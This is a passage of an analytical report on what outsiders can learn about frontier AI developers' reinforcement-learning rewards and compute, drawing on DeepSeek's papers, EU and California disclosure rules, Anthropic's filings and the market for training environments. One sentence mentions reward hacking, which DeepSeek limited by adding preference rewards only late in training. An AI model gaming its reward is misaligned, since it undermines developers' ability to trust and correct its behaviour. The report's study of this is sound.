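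For the coding tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the fixes people had written for them. An AI agent then tried to build a working copy of each project. DeepSeek kept the copy only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no tests that had passed before. The tests could then score any new attempt to fix the same bug.

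An agent also built the general tasks. It filled a database with information, wrote tools for searching it, and proposed a simple task with a solution and a function that checks solutions. It then made the task harder step by step. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no hotel or restaurant appears twice and the budget for meals depends on the price of the hotel. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can check one easily. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

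In this table, "real" refers only to the tools, such as a live web search. The score still comes from a check or a grader that DeepSeek controls, and none of the four categories uses a real-world outcome reward. DeepSeek also states that the prompts for its real environments did not come from user interactions, and the remaining prompts are synthetic. These tasks therefore almost certainly did not use live-use rewards, since no user was waiting for the answer.

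The split between closed verifiers and model graders is less clear because the search tasks use both. To better reflect real use, DeepSeek added examples from its older helpfulness training data to the search tasks, and a model grader scores these against detailed rubrics. DeepSeek doesn't say how many it added or whether the count of 50,275 search tasks includes them. The other three categories use automatic checks and make up 41 percent of the tasks, so closed verifiers scored between 41 and 100 percent of the listed tasks.

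The table omits two other parts of the RL: reasoning problems, which also have rule-based rewards, and general requests such as writing, where a model grades responses using a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek gives no task counts for either. It also doesn't break down rollouts or computation by category, although it puts the total budget for post-training at more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. A reward source with 2 percent of the tasks can take up half of the computation, as in the hypothetical run with 1,000 tasks.

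Before the final RL stage, DeepSeek trained specialist models for mathematics, programming, search and other fields, each with its own large-scale RL, then used their outputs as training examples for the final model. Tests used to reward the coding specialist therefore also influenced the final model, through examples that carried no score. An outsider who counted only the rewards in the last stage would miss this influence.

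So even an unusually open report gives only part of the reward mix, and this one is a year old. Closed developers probably use the same categories of reward, but the report is a poor guide to how much they use each one. DeepSeek argued that open models were falling behind partly because their developers spent too little on post-training, and a richer company could afford many more human reviewers.

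### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. The European Commission's template sorts training data by origin, with headings for public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources.

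In the user data section of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI had to state whether it trained the model on interactions with the model itself, and it answered no. This is only weak evidence against rewards from live use, because OpenAI dated the summary September 2, the day before the model went on sale in the EU, and the public had barely had a chance to interact with the model.

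A second question covers interactions with the company's other products. OpenAI answered yes and named ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. This confirms that OpenAI used user data but not how, because the answer would have been the same whether it had added old conversations to pretraining or turned millions of thumbs-up ratings into a reward.

The first question may become more useful over time. OpenAI states that the summary also covers later releases in the model's lifecycle, and the Commission expects companies that keep training a model on new data to update its summary. If an updated summary changes the answer from no to yes, outsiders will know that OpenAI has started to train the model on data from its own deployment, but not whether that training uses a reward.

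The synthetic-data field has a similar gap. It requires OpenAI to name the models that generated training data, and OpenAI listed GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, along with specialized internal and third-party models. But the template has no field for models that produce scores, which is mostly what a model grader does. OpenAI could have given the same answer if GPT-5.6 had graded every rollout in Astra's training.

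Under "other sources", OpenAI reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work. The professionals may have written example answers for Astra to imitate, which would involve no reward. They may instead have written tasks and rubrics for a model grader, or compared pairs of answers for a preference reward. OpenAI also acquired private datasets from third parties and describes them only as covering diverse domains and contexts. Any RL environments it bought might be included in these datasets, but the template doesn't distinguish an environment from a collection of documents.

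The template is no better for estimating amounts. OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, without separating pretraining from RL. Companies may also leave dynamic datasets out of their size estimates, and a constant stream of user feedback would plausibly count as one.

### What regulators and Californians can see

EU regulators can ask for more than the public can. The AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". That last requirement comes closer to covering the reward source than anything in the public summary, but a company could respond to it with a detailed list of graders or a vague sentence about helpfulness and safety.

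The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, turns these requirements into a standard form. OpenAI says in its summary that it has signed the code, and Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code. Both companies should therefore have a completed form for each new model, but the code doesn't require them to publish it. The Act also lets the Commission demand further information, so it could ask for the mix of reward sources.

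California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training datasets, including those used for fine-tuning. The description must cover the types of labels in any labeled dataset. A record of which answer a reviewer preferred is arguably a label, so a careful developer might mention preference data in the description. Unit tests aren't labels, and it's unclear whether environments count as datasets, so developers may not have to disclose either.

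California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law doesn't require them to describe their rewards. It does protect employees who report certain serious dangers, and such an employee could know the mix of reward sources.

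| Document | Who can read it | Item closest to a reward source |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Anyone | Whether user interactions or synthetic data went into training |
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | What the model is designed to optimize for |
| AB 2013 description | Anyone | Types of labels in the datasets |
| SB 53 transparency report | Anyone | None |

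These laws mostly treat training as something a company does with a collection of content. That made sense when the main dispute was over copyrighted text. In RL, the model writes most of the training text itself, and the rule that scores this text is what matters for the model's behavior.

### Permission to train on chats

In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. The setting was on by default. If users left it on, Anthropic could keep new and resumed conversations for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refused. The change did not cover business customers or companies that use Claude through its API.

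Such a change doesn't necessarily mean that live-use rewards are about to start. Anthropic's earlier policy already let it train on conversations that users sent as feedback, for example by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and these rated conversations are the easiest to turn into a reward. The new terms mainly added unrated conversations, which Anthropic could use as text to imitate or as a source of realistic practice tasks. It could also try to extract a reward from them, as Cursor does.

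Anthropic's five-year retention period is weak evidence about its training method. A loop like Cursor's needs fresh data, so a company that keeps conversations for five years is more likely to be planning to train later models on them, using logs or batches of feedback. Anthropic justified the period by the length of its development cycles, which fits this reading, but it could still run a faster loop on the same data.

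Many of the longest and most valuable tasks come from business customers. If Anthropic does use live-use rewards, these exclusions would limit it largely to consumer chats and individual programmers, unless business customers agree separately. An outsider should therefore check the business terms for signs of such agreements, which would let Anthropic train on work whose results take weeks to appear.

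### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found that companies were especially secretive about training data and computation.

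The index helps an outsider decide whose documents to read first. But a total score is weak evidence about rewards, because it combines training data with matters such as usage policies and the model's effects on society. A company can gain points by naming its web crawler and licensed datasets while disclosing nothing about its graders, so the individual answers are more useful than the ranking. The fall in the average is also hard to interpret, because the researchers revised their criteria between the two editions.

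### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, so a definite statement there about how Anthropic trains its models would deserve more trust than one in a system card or blog post.

But a prospectus is a poor source of information about which rewards a company uses in training. US accounting rules require a company to report its research and development costs, but not to divide them by training stage or reward source. Payments to human reviewers, purchases of environments and computation for RL can all be included in the same total. A new accounting standard, for financial years that start after December 15, 2026, will require listed companies to break down their main expenses into categories such as employee pay and depreciation.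 That would separate salaries from the depreciation of chips, but it wouldn't show whether the chips were used for pretraining or for a particular kind of RL.

Risk factors, the section where a company warns investors about what could go wrong, are also weak evidence because companies write them broadly to protect themselves. A warning that a model might learn unintended behavior from its training would apply whatever mix of rewards the company used, but a warning about losing access to a particular type of reward data would be much more informative. A company that didn't rely on that data would have little reason to include it.

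*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the filing's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps build better AI. This makes it more likely that Anthropic trains its models on research tasks, but it doesn't show whether the reward comes from a quick automatic test, a model grader's opinion of a paper, or an experiment that takes weeks. The article also notes that Anthropic discusses problems over data retention with Fable. A company must store sessions to learn from them in batches, but it may also store them to catch misuse.

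The filing is preliminary, and Anthropic will amend it before the sale, so outsiders can compare the versions. The Securities and Exchange Commission also publishes its letters to a company and the company's replies some weeks after it completes a review. If its staff asked what Anthropic's research spending consists of, the reply could contain a breakdown that Anthropic wasn't required to include in the prospectus.

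## How much computing goes to reinforcement learning, and what does that reveal?

Accounting rules don't require Anthropic to report reinforcement learning (RL) separately from its other research, but several other developers have voluntarily disclosed partial computing figures. Outsiders can use these to estimate the RL compute ratio, which is the computation a developer uses for RL divided by the computation it uses for pretraining. In early 2025 the ratio was small at every leading developer. By mid-2026 it was probably near or above 1 for a few models. The ratio limits how much training any reward could have driven, but it is poor evidence of which rewards the developer used.

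### Counting operations

Researchers measure computation in arithmetic operations. To process one token, a model multiplies a number by each active weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. Pretraining does both for every token, so a model with $N$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens needs

$$C_{\text{pre}} \approx 6ND$$

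Parameters here are weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and $N$ counts only those.

RL costs more per token because the model has to write its own training text first. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts $2N$ operations for each token the model samples and $6N$ for each token used in an update. If another model does the grading, its work comes on top:

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx 2N\,T_{\text{gen}} + 6N\,T_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{grader}}$$

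A developer that trains once on every generated token therefore needs about $8N$ operations per token, not counting grading. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure, and raises it to $10N$ if the developer also runs a reference model, a frozen copy that helps to stop the trained model from drifting too far from where it started. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that training on mathematics can work with little or none of this restraint, so the computing per token may vary between subjects in one run.

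The $8N$ rule greatly overestimates computing when a developer discards most of what the model generates. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes training an agent with GRPO and dropping every group in which all rollouts earned the same reward. Generation took 89 percent of the operations and training took 11 percent. Those shares imply that the updates covered about 4 percent of the tokens and that the run averaged roughly $2.2N$ operations per token.

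Both formulas also leave out most of the computing used for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. That computing grows with the length of the text, so the formulas undercount long rollouts the most.

### What a tenth of the pretraining budget buys

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which V3.2 descends, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

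$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Epoch AI's figure for the same model is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A tenth of the $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ total is $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, enough for about 1.1 trillion RL tokens at $8N$ operations per token.

A tenth of the *cost* buys fewer tokens than a tenth of the computation, because chips do less useful work per hour in RL. A model generates text one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory again at each step, so the chips are often waiting for data. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) gives this as the reason a rollout step was much more expensive than an update on text of similar length. Engineers measure the effect by utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. In *Final training runs account for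 a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. At the midpoints, 0.25 and 0.125, an hour on the same chip does half as much work in RL as in pretraining, which reduces the 1.1 trillion tokens to about 0.56 trillion. The appendix uses a lower range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10, and its midpoint would reduce the figure to about 0.24 trillion.

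| What the tenth is a share of | Assumption about RL | Tokens it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | $8N$ per token | 1.1 trillion |
| Operations | $10N$ per token, with a reference model | 0.89 trillion |
| Operations | $2.2N$ per token, most rollouts discarded | 4 trillion |
| Cost | $8N$ per token, utilization 0.125 | 0.56 trillion |
| Cost | $8N$ per token, utilization 0.055 | 0.24 trillion |

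The example is only illustrative. DeepSeek's published share covers all of V3.2's post-training, including the specialist models and the examples they generated, and DeepSeek doesn't say how much of that was RL. The denominator is also uncertain, because DeepSeek trained V3.2 on another 944 billion tokens of ordinary text to adapt it to a new attention mechanism. Counting those tokens as pretraining would make the denominator about 6 percent larger.

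### The figures developers have disclosed

In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that spending on RL was "small for all players" and that companies were racing to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That June, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) still described it as generally small compared with pretraining.

DeepSeek-R1, from the same January, is a useful test of how well outsiders can estimate such spending. Epoch AI estimated that its RL used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 2 trillion tokens, which would have cost about $1 million and come to about 20 percent of the base model's pretraining. DeepSeek later published more detail alongside a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which Scientific American covered in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. According to *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the model's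 documentation, the work took 147,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $294,000, or about 5 percent of the roughly $6 million cost of pretraining. The estimate was therefore more than three times too high in dollars, even though anyone could download the model and read about its training method.

A chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, in April 2025, shows the finished model with ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1. The presenters didn't explain the axis. Epoch AI thinks it almost certainly shows RL compute, because an early version of o1, with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, already scored around 25 percent on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. If the axis showed total training compute, a model with so little would probably have failed. If Epoch is right, the chart shows how fast OpenAI increased its RL compute, but outsiders can't work out what share of o3's training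 compute went to RL without knowing how much RL compute o1 used.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, went further in July 2025. Its launch video for Grok 4 included a chart with pretraining in white and RL in orange, and the two looked about equal. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, takes the chart as a sign that xAI had reached parity. xAI's own announcement says that it ran the RL on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips, but it isn't clear whether the bars show operations or chip time. If they show chip time, equal bars would mean an RL compute ratio of about 0.5 at Denain and Wu's main midpoints, or about 0.2 with the lower range in their appendix.

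Two other claims from the same launch are easy to confuse with the chart. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said it used ten times more than any rival model. Neither claim compares RL compute with pretraining compute. Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million, but that estimate relies partly on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, so it isn't an independent check.

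*DeepSeek-V3.2*, from December 2025, reports a "post-training computational budget exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". This gives a minimum but no maximum. It also compares a computational budget with a cost, so a reader can't be sure whether to correct for utilization.

The highest figures come from Cursor, which started from models that other companies had pretrained. Cursor says that Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, "scaled reinforcement learning by over 20x" compared with the first Composer. At the launch, Cursor also said that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Outsiders can't turn that comparison into a number of operations because Cursor didn't name the base model. Post-training can also include more than RL.

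In May 2026, Cursor announced that 85 percent of Composer 2.5's total compute went into "additional training and RL". The Chinese company Moonshot used the other 15 percent to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, the open models on which Composer 2.5 is built. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of Cursor's own training for the previous model, the first of which was continued pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the newsletter The Batch, says that Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe. Cursor's 85 percent therefore includes some pretraining, and dividing 85 by 15 to get 5.7 overstates the ratio of RL to pretraining compute. If everything except RL counts as pretraining, the ratio was 0.74 if RL was half of Cursor's share and 0.09 if it was a tenth.

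| Model | What the developer disclosed | Compared with | RL compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 10 times the compute | o1, probably its RL alone | Unknown |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Bars of about equal size | Its own pretraining | About 1, or 0.2 to 0.5 if the bars show chip time |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | More than 10% for all post-training | Pretraining cost | Unknown |
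| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | More than 100% for all post-training | The base model's pretraining | Unknown, possibly above 1 |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | 85% for Cursor's own training | All computation, including Moonshot's | At most 5.7 |

Later releases in 2026 have added little. For the larger model in its V4 preview, DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion tokens, which implies at least $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for pretraining. DeepSeek trained specialists with RL and then merged them by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. To calculate the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, an outsider would need the token counts for every specialist and would have to decide whether the merging counts as RL. For Grok 4.5, Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports training on tens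 of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but gives no breakdown by training stage.

### Did RL catch up with pretraining by 2026?

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that if developers kept multiplying reinforcement learning (RL) compute by ten every three to five months, as OpenAI had between o1 and o3, RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, probably by 2026. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow.

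Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and the largest training runs were above $10^{26}$. That gap is about 2.2 factors of ten, which at this growth rate would take 7 to 11 months to close from January 2025. The overestimate of R1's computing hardly matters, because a threefold error moves the date by less than three months.

Developers' disclosures since then fit the forecast for some models. Grok 4 may have reached parity within two months of the forecast, and Cursor's post-training used more computing than its base model's pretraining the following winter. DeepSeek gave a floor of 10 percent at the end of 2025, which doesn't show whether it was near parity. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have reached parity, though Ord guessed in November 2025 that they were close but not quite there.

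Cursor is also a poor test of Epoch AI's forecast, because its RL share is high partly because another company did most of the pretraining. The forecast was about RL on the scale of the largest training runs, and RL that uses more compute than the pretraining of a modest base model can still be well below that scale.

A developer can lower its ratio of RL to pretraining compute while using more compute for RL. In May 2026, Cursor said that it and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. Training from scratch adds pretraining compute, which lowers the ratio even if the RL run is the company's longest. OpenAI's ratio may have risen earlier. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model. If so, pretraining compute stayed the same for 18 months, and every increase in RL compute raised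 the ratio in proportion.

### How far will developers raise the ratio?

What the amount of RL computing reveals depends on how much the extra computing improves the model. Ord argues that it improves the model little, citing a chart OpenAI published when it launched o1. One panel plots the AIME score against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer. Each covers roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, extra inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while extra RL raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 100 squared, or 10,000, times more RL compute.

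Ord then checked this against the chart for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent. The 10,000 figure is a round number, since a straight line through the o1 scores gives about 4,000 and one through the o3 scores gives about 7,000.

The poor return mattered little while RL was cheap. If the RL compute ratio is $r$, ten times as much RL multiplies the total training compute by

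$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

When the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute is 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9 percent to the total. At a ratio of 0.1 it adds 82 percent, and at 1 it makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that one or two more jumps might follow GPT-5 before further scaling required large increases in total compute.

Epoch AI accepts much of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) but doubts the 10,000 figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes, the slopes depend on a few points, and outsiders don't know the details that can change them. A better algorithm can also make RL more efficient. In one study of RL scaling, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little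 reason to economize when RL was a tiny part of its costs, and that RL tasks and environments have probably improved since.

The reply also disputes how long the burden on inference will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, distilled models behind some of these savings.

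Models have continued to improve rapidly in 2026, which fits Epoch AI's view better than a strict reading of Ord's. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers have also spent more on pretraining and inference.

The dispute matters to outsiders because some of them estimate RL compute from performance. Ord noticed that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on two benchmarks, and thought this fit the pattern expected if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL. If OpenAI had meanwhile doubled the slope, as the improved method did in the study that Epoch AI cites, about three times as much RL would have produced the same gain. An outsider who sees only the performance can't tell whether OpenAI used more RL or a better method.

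An outsider also can't calculate the ratio of pretraining to RL by assuming that the developer chose the best one. Shen and colleagues trained small models on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with a closed verifier, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose with the total budget, from 5 to 32 percent of all computation for a model with 20 million parameters. But in a theoretical paper, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises at first and then falls, with pretraining taking the largest part. Neither result comes from a model close to the frontier, and the two conflict on the best split for a developer with a very large computing budget.

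### The same ratio with different rewards

Suppose two developers both have an RL compute ratio of 1, but one scores every rollout with unit tests and the other pays reviewers to compare answers. Their ratios match because they are calculated from the numbers of tokens and weights, regardless of how the rollouts were scored.

*DeepSeek R1* lists 41,000 chip-hours for training the final model, but a compute figure can't show which rewards were used. Its description of a late, 1,700-step stage of RL is valuable evidence about the mix. That stage used rule-based rewards for reasoning and reward models for general requests, and DeepSeek added the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, to limit reward hacking.

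Cursor's high figures aren't evidence that its rewards come mainly from live use either, although Cursor is known for training on it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes simulated sessions with rewards for correct and concise code, coding style and communication. Cursor then added many more synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5. Developers can run simulated tasks in parallel as fast as their chips allow, but they have to wait for customers to reply and for sales to happen. A very high RL compute ratio may therefore even be slight evidence against rewards coming mostly from open-world signals.

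Model graders are the main exception, because they need computing of their own. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems and divided the compute among rollouts, updates and grading. Rule-based rewards take almost no compute to calculate, and in the best runs that used them, about 72 percent of the compute went to updating the weights. When a model scored the steps of each solution instead, grading took a noticeable share of the compute and the share for updates fell to about 44 percent. They warn against treating these percentages as a general rule.

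An outsider who knew only the total amount of computing could still fail to detect a grader. If a grader as large as the trained model reads each rollout once, it adds about $2N$ per token, raising the total from $8N$ to $10N$. A reference model adds the same amount. Closed verifiers can also use a lot of computing, but Patel and Kourabi note that most environments run on servers without AI chips, so a count of chip-hours would not include it.

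Longer tasks also raise the ratio. The 1.1 trillion tokens in the DeepSeek example could be 110 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens or 1.1 million rollouts of a million tokens. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), points out that a pass-or-fail score gives the model at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, while pretraining provides about three bits per token for most of its course. So a developer that moves from short problems to long projects could use ten times as much compute for RL and give the model fewer scores than before. The argument about long-run goals depends on the length of the tasks, but the same increase in compute could come from more short problems.

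The essay adds that these are only upper limits. Partial credit can carry more than one bit, and one bit about whether a repair worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a forum comment.

A low ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute is more informative, because it rules out some kinds of training. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with 90 steps of RL, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, for a total of 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI estimates that these used less than 0.01 percent as much compute as pretraining. Microsoft therefore can't have trained this model with RL on millions of long projects, whatever the reward source.

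Even then, other rewards may have shaped the model through its training examples, as with DeepSeek's specialists. Before the RL, Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, which had itself been trained with RL. Nvidia likewise trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on DeepSeek-R1's outputs before an RL stage that used less than 1 percent as much computing as the base model's pretraining. These models' ratios of RL to pretraining computing would not include the RL done by OpenAI or DeepSeek.

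### Computing that the ratio leaves out

Live-use training can add very little to the reported figure. In a simulated session, the developer uses about $8N$ operations per token to generate the rollout and train on it. When a customer requests the work, the generation already counts as customer service, so training adds only about $6N$. The saving is larger in chip time, because generation uses chips less efficiently, and it would be larger still for a developer that generates far more than it trains on. In the *Divergent Paths* experiment, counting the rollouts as customer service would have removed 89 percent of the operations from the RL budget.

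Suppose a developer runs a loop like Cursor's on a model with 32 billion active parameters, the size of Composer 2.5, and trains on 2 billion tokens (an invented figure) in each five-hour cycle. One cycle takes about $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. After a month, the developer has updated the weights 144 times based on users' reactions and used $5.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That is 1.7 percent of the pretraining compute in the DeepSeek example, too little for an outsider to notice when estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. A compute figure published at launch would not include the loop.

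Developers also do a lot of RL outside the final training run. About 101,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours listed for DeepSeek-R1 went to R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained with RL alone. The final model's 41,000 hours equal about 1.4 percent of the computing used for pretraining, compared with 5 percent for the whole project. Choosing the tasks also takes computing. Patel and Kourabi mention that one RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen used fewer than 4,000 questions, but finding questions of the right difficulty required running models on many candidates.

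Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with each company's total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, they made up 12.3 percent (Z.ai) and 22.6 percent (MiniMax), though MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

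Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing grew to about $9 billion in 2025, even though Epoch thinks GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. An outsider who tracked only final runs would have thought OpenAI was cutting back. But adding all the experiments to the ratio would create a different error, because developers run experiments partly to find out which rewards work. The ratio would then count computing used to test rewards that failed and never shaped a released model.

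Wilhelm and Kao recommend that anyone who reports RL compute give separate figures for rollouts, updates and grading. Outsiders could then estimate how much computing the model graders used. They still couldn't tell whether rewards came from unit tests or customers' replies, because reading a score from either takes almost no computing.

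## What do spending and hiring reveal?

Outsiders can learn more about reward sources from a developer's purchases and job postings than from its computing use, because two rewards that use the same amount of computing can require very different resources. A developer that trains on simulated office work has to buy or build the simulation, while one that trains on customers' reactions already has the customers. This evidence is mostly about training in sandboxes. It rarely shows whether a closed verifier or a model grader produced the scores, and a developer could greatly expand its live-use rewards without any unusual purchases or job postings.

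### What a developer buys

Vendors usually sell an environment together with its tasks, each consisting of a prompt and a grader. In a copy of Excel, for example, the model might have to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a correct one. Barber and Denain note that one office environment can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one, because loading another project is easy. Engineers build the software. According to SemiAnalysis, people from the relevant profession then design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the scoring, either as a strict check or as a rubric.

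Most public price figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026. They interviewed 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and newer developers, nine on calls and nine in writing. The interviewees are anonymous, and some were selling environments, which gave them a reason to describe a booming market. But the price range for tasks came from several people, including a researcher on the buying side, so it is probably about right for that period.

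| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Two startup founders, independently |
| One contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Founders and a researcher |

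Interviewees expected the fastest growth in office workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One thought mathematics "might be shrinking", and another said mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other skills less. But a fall in purchases of mathematics tasks would be poor evidence that developers train less on mathematics, because most of these problems need no environment and are therefore easy for developers to produce themselves.

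### What would $1 billion buy?

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If all of it went on tasks at the usual prices, the number of tasks would be between

$$\frac{10^9}{2{,}000} = 500{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{10^9}{200} = 5{,}000{,}000$$

Anthropic would have bought roughly 6 to 60 times as many tasks as the approximately 85,000 agent tasks DeepSeek listed for V3.2. The range would be lower if Anthropic paid for exclusive rights, which SemiAnalysis says it often did with new vendors. It is unclear from the interviews whether the usual prices include exclusivity.

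Training on the tasks costs more than buying them. Mechanize, a startup that sells software-engineering environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during reinforcement learning.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Computing at $2,400 per task |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $2,000, times 5 for exclusive rights | 100,000 | $240 million |
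| $200, times 4 for exclusive rights | 1.25 million | $3 billion |

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The range of $1.2 billion to $12 billion is 3 to 30 percent of that annual rate. But the rate is too high for the year that Anthropic had discussed, which was nearly over by then, because spending had grown quickly during it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the prospectus's total for the first half of 2026. Adding the third quarter brings the total to about $19 billion for nine months, and $12 billion would be almost two-thirds of that.

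The upper figure is hard to believe, because Anthropic also had to pay for pretraining, experiments and a service that brought in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half alone. It also depends on a $200 task using as much computing as a $2,000 one. The cheaper task is probably shorter, and Mechanize may have been thinking of the demanding tasks it sells. Mechanize also benefits from a high estimate, because developers have more reason to pay for a good task if they use more computing on it.

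### What did Anthropic actually spend?

Anthropic has not published what it later spent on environments, and no one has publicly confirmed that the $1 billion was budgeted, so outsiders can only set rough bounds on the amount.

Total costs give one bound. Epoch AI relied on projections that The Information had obtained, in which Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies spending of $9.7 billion. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent In AI* (2026), a repost of Epoch's figures, attributes $6.8 billion of this to computing. The remaining $2.9 billion had to cover salaries, data, environments and everything else, so $1 billion is possible but very large for a company of Anthropic's size at the time. Its budget had grown a great deal by mid-2026, so the bound for that year would be looser.

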